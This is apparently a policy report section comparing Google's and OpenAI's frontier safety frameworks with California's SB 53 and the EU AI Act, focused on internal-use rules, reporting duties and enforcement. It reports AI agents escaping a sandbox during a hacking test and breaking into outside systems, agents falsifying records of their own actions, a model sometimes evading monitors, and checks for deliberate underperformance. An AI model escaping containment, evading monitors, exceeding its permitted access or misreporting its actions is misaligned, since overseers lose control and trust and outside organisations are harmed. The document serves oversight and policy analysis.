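The rules for internal use depend on which kind of level the model has reached.

| Level reached | Further development | Internal use | External release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any misuse level | Adequate security | Adequate security | Adequate security and an acceptable remaining risk of misuse |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Adequate security | For high-risk uses, also an acceptable risk from misalignment | The same for every release |
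| Either research level | Adequate security | For high-risk uses, also an acceptable risk and a safety case | The same for every release |

Google's framework therefore requires no safeguards on internal use of a highly capable hacking model unless the model has also reached one of the levels in the merged domain. Google thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to address the risk of staff misusing it. OpenAI, by contrast, requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of such a model.

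Google is better at defining which internal uses matter. In September 2025 it extended safety cases to "large-scale" internal deployments of models that reached the advanced research levels. Version 3.1 refers instead to high-risk deployments, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. Purpose is a better criterion than size, since only a few OpenAI staff used the research model that led July's break-in. But Google defines internal deployment as a release to its employees. That may not cover tests, and OpenAI's models escaped during one.

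### Gemini 4 Argon

Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. The defenders got the model without its cyber guardrails, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). Google released the model generally on 13 October, about two weeks later.

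The framework permits such a start. Google may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. Argon's staged release does not by itself show that the model had reached the cyber level, because Google also applies safeguards to models below that level.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses Argon against the critical levels in all four domains and against both tracked levels. Outside testers examined the three misuse domains. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google also considered whether Argon had recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed. It tested how well the model resisted jailbreaks for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm.

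Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved. If this is right, Argon did not reach the acceleration level, and probably not the automation level either.

A month later, Anthropic announced it had met its own research threshold. Google's models may contribute less to research than Anthropic's, or the two companies may be measuring different things. Google's level counts only acceleration that has already happened, not forecasts like Anthropic's. Because Google gives no number for "substantially", outsiders can't tell whether the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic would have met Google's level.

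Google made another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, generally available on 10 November, only four weeks after the previous release (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). With releases this close together, it matters what Google counts as a new model. Under the framework, two versions are the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. The second version then needs a full assessment only if it has changed enough.

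### Who decides

The framework's governance section is three sentences long. Google writes that it has a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure", with clearly allocated responsibilities, escalation procedures, and legal, compliance and safety reviews. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that Google does not say who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree.

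The same assessment calls version 3.1 a meaningful improvement overall, mainly because of the tracked levels and the stronger security standard. Both parts of this verdict seem right. The tracked levels make Google look at some dangers earlier, but "the appropriate governance function" is undefined and could be a committee of safety experts or an executive under pressure to launch. OpenAI's framework gives its chief executive a great deal of power, but outsiders at least know who is responsible.

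The assessment also criticises how little Google commits to outside review. Google consults external experts "as needed", but doesn't say when it would need them or what they would see. The reviewer suggested that Google publish something like Anthropic's Risk Reports. The Argon report partly does this, with an overall assessment of the risk of losing control of the model and a list of the key assumptions behind it.

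Google reviews the framework and its own compliance with it at least once a year. If it finds that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, it "aims" to share relevant information with governments, but it makes no similar promise to tell the public.

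## What the law adds in California and the European Union

California and the European Union have turned some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet both sets of rules. It is the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish. It is also the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act.

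In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. OpenAI therefore has two frameworks for many of the same dangers but names only the newer one as its legal framework in California.

### Two frameworks for the same dangers

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
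|---|---|---|
| Harm it is meant to prevent | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| AI self-improvement | High and Critical | Part of loss of control |
| Loss of control | Studies related abilities, without thresholds | Tiers 1 to 3, mostly exploratory |
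| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | Covered, but with no description of the tiers |
| Consequence of the top level | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | None specific to that level |

The legal framework covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. An attack that killed 200 people would count under the legal framework but would not be "severe harm" under the Preparedness Framework.

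For cyberattacks, Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, and Tier 2 is close to High. The main addition is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by chain-of-thought monitoring. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control.

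The legal framework also covers fewer models. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, while the Preparedness Framework has no such limit. A smaller model that was unusually good at hacking could be rated High without SB 53 applying to it.

### The promises OpenAI left out

The most important omission from OpenAI's legal framework is the halt at Critical. In that framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, and the promise covers only deployment, not development.

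The legal framework also leaves out the requirement for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for hacking. It predates OpenAI's rules on monitoring and offline training.

Whether SB 53 also binds OpenAI to the Preparedness Framework is debatable. The law defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which describes both the Preparedness Framework and OpenAI's separate legal framework. The legal framework also refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions. But OpenAI clearly states that the legal framework is the one it offers under SB 53, so a prosecutor would have a much easier case if OpenAI broke a promise in that document.

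SB 53 gives the Preparedness Framework some indirect legal protection by banning materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If OpenAI falsely said it had halted development of a Critical model, it could be liable for the statement even if halting was voluntary. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

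### What each law requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's duties come from the AI Act and, for companies that signed it, the code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

| Duty | California | European Union |
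|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one and comply with it | OpenAI keeps one under the code and publishes a summary |
| New models | Publish summaries of the risk assessments and their results by the time of release | OpenAI documents its assessment in a model report and considers updating it at least every six months |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report "without undue delay"; the code allows 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm |
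| Changes to the framework | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | OpenAI promises a public changelog with justifications within 30 days |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel | The AI Office runs a confidential reporting tool |
| Enforcement | The Attorney General sues | The AI Office can demand documents, test models and impose fines |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

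EU fines can be much larger than California's. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face an EU fine of up to €300 million. In California, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law treats as large, and a much smaller share of revenue for OpenAI. An earlier version of the California bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Late changes to the bill also narrowed the kinds of incident that developers must report.

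California's whistleblower rules protect staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These staff can report a serious danger or a breach of SB 53 to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the rules do not cover reports to journalists. It is unclear whether they would protect an on-call engineer who noticed an agent misbehaving if safety incidents were not part of that engineer's job, though the state's general whistleblower law might.

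SB 53 also covers models that only staff use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential.

The European Commission began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). TNW (The Next Web) reported that the unit using the new powers, in the Commission's AI Office, had 36 people. The office prefers to settle problems through technical discussions with companies and plans to use its formal powers where discussions fall short, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter.

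### Following a policy is different from being safe

SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of the bill did not prescribe particular standards for companies' plans, and the final law doesn't either.

Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models, with filters that each stop 80% of harmful requests. The first company's framework promised that its filters would stop 95%, while the second's promised only "appropriate" filters. The first company has clearly broken SB 53, but the second probably has not.

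The first company could also have lowered its figure to 80% just before the release. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so the public might not find out until the model was already in use. The law sets no standard for the justification.

The EU's rules go further because they require providers of the most advanced models to address the models' risks, and the AI Office can fine a company that refuses to take corrective measures. A regulator could therefore object to a weak safeguard even if the company had followed its own policy. But under OpenAI's description of how it meets the code, the company still decides which risks are acceptable. It is too early to know how often the AI Office will disagree with such decisions.

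### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking its own legal framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published a risk tier in any category for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations in 2026. Three violations could cost OpenAI at most $3 million. OpenAI says it is confident it complies.

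For cyberattacks, the omission matters little, because readers can infer from OpenAI's Critical rating that Astra should be Tier 3. The missing loss-of-control tier is more serious, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating. A tier would have shown whether OpenAI considered Astra's occasional success at evading monitors close to the "reliable" evasion that defines Tier 2.

OpenAI could defend itself by citing its framework's wording, which promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable". But SB 53 requires a developer to publish summaries of the assessments it carries out under its framework. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under this framework, it should have published a summary of the result. If it didn't assess Astra, it would have to explain why an assessment was not appropriate for its first Critical model, released less than two months after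 other models had escaped a sandbox.

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed that one too. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### Did OpenAI have to report the July escape?

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused none of these. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

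Soon after the incident, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked it against these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report it. They thought the agents might have used every available means to finish their task, which is not necessarily deception. They considered the last condition the hardest to meet, because the incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

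The case for reporting became stronger in August, when METR said that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, though there was little sign that they meant to deceive people. OpenAI also concluded that its agents could attack hardened production systems, which makes it easier to argue that the incident demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

The escape happened during a test, but that probably does not settle the question. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

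State officials decided that the law did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR published its findings about falsified records 16 days later.

The state might not have learned much from a report anyway, because a report needs to include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so the public could have learned less from a mandatory report than from OpenAI's voluntary one.

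OpenAI's conduct can also be tested against its legal framework, which lists running models in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default", meaning limits on outgoing network traffic, among the company's security measures. OpenAI could answer that it did restrict the agents' traffic and that the restriction failed. That answer would treat the measure as a promise to have a safeguard, which is much easier to keep than a promise that the safeguard will work.

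### The stronger case in Europe

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty does not depend on deception. OpenAI disclosed the July incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

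The main doubt is whether the reporting duty covers unreleased models. The duty begins once a company puts a model on the market, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack. It is harder to argue that the duty does not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, because OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. But if a future escape involved only unreleased models, the company might not have to report it, even though those may be its most capable models.

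OpenAI's other incidents show that the threshold for reporting is unclear. OpenAI filed an EU report about the agents that took over a German website, but the Commission would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the deadline. Nobody had shown that the takeover caused measurable harm, and the code's deadlines do not clearly cover misbehaviour without harm. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a separate incident, known as "RubyGems".

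### What the authorities have done

In August, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He subpoenaed OpenAI for information in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The investigation can go ahead even though OpenAI did not have to file an incident report, because he also enforces the rest of SB 53 and other state laws.

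Other states have also acted. A group of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August.

On the same day, the AI Office sent AI companies its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had asked both companies for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report.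 These requests may be the ones sent in August.

All of these steps gather information. None of them is a fine or a finding that OpenAI broke SB 53 or the AI Act.

### Should the law build on companies' own frameworks?

California's legislators wanted to use the industry's expertise. They found that the major developers had already made frameworks a best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Requiring frameworks was a quick way to improve that reporting, and companies can update their own policies faster than a legislature can amend a law.

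Detailed standards are also hard to set in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology, reviewing a separate OpenAI policy proposal, points out that the proposal's most important requirements rely on tests and audit methods that do not yet exist. A legal checklist written in 2025 would probably not have included a warning about agents sharing a message board. OpenAI's own framework did not include one either, so the industry's expertise has limits too.

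The main objection is that companies write the rules and can change them. SB 53 also gives a company a reason to promise less, since the company can be fined for breaking a specific promise but not for omitting one. OpenAI's two documents are consistent with this incentive, because its strictest promise is in the voluntary one, the Preparedness Framework. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was trying to avoid liability, and OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework has a different purpose, which includes advancing the science of managing severe risks.

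Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with reporting. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company can reduce its obligations by looking less carefully.

It is probably best to keep the companies' frameworks and add a few legal minimums. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the July incident. An audit might have found that nobody was monitoring the ExploitGym runs, but an annual one could easily have come too late. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, as TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

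Reporting would be the easiest place to start. Arnold and Llerena recommend that developers report stolen models and losses of control even if nobody has been hurt. California's law has a gap here, and New York's and Illinois's laws share it because they define a critical safety incident exactly as California does.

The governor's office says SB 53 was designed to be updated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not have to make a recommendation on the definition of a critical safety incident.
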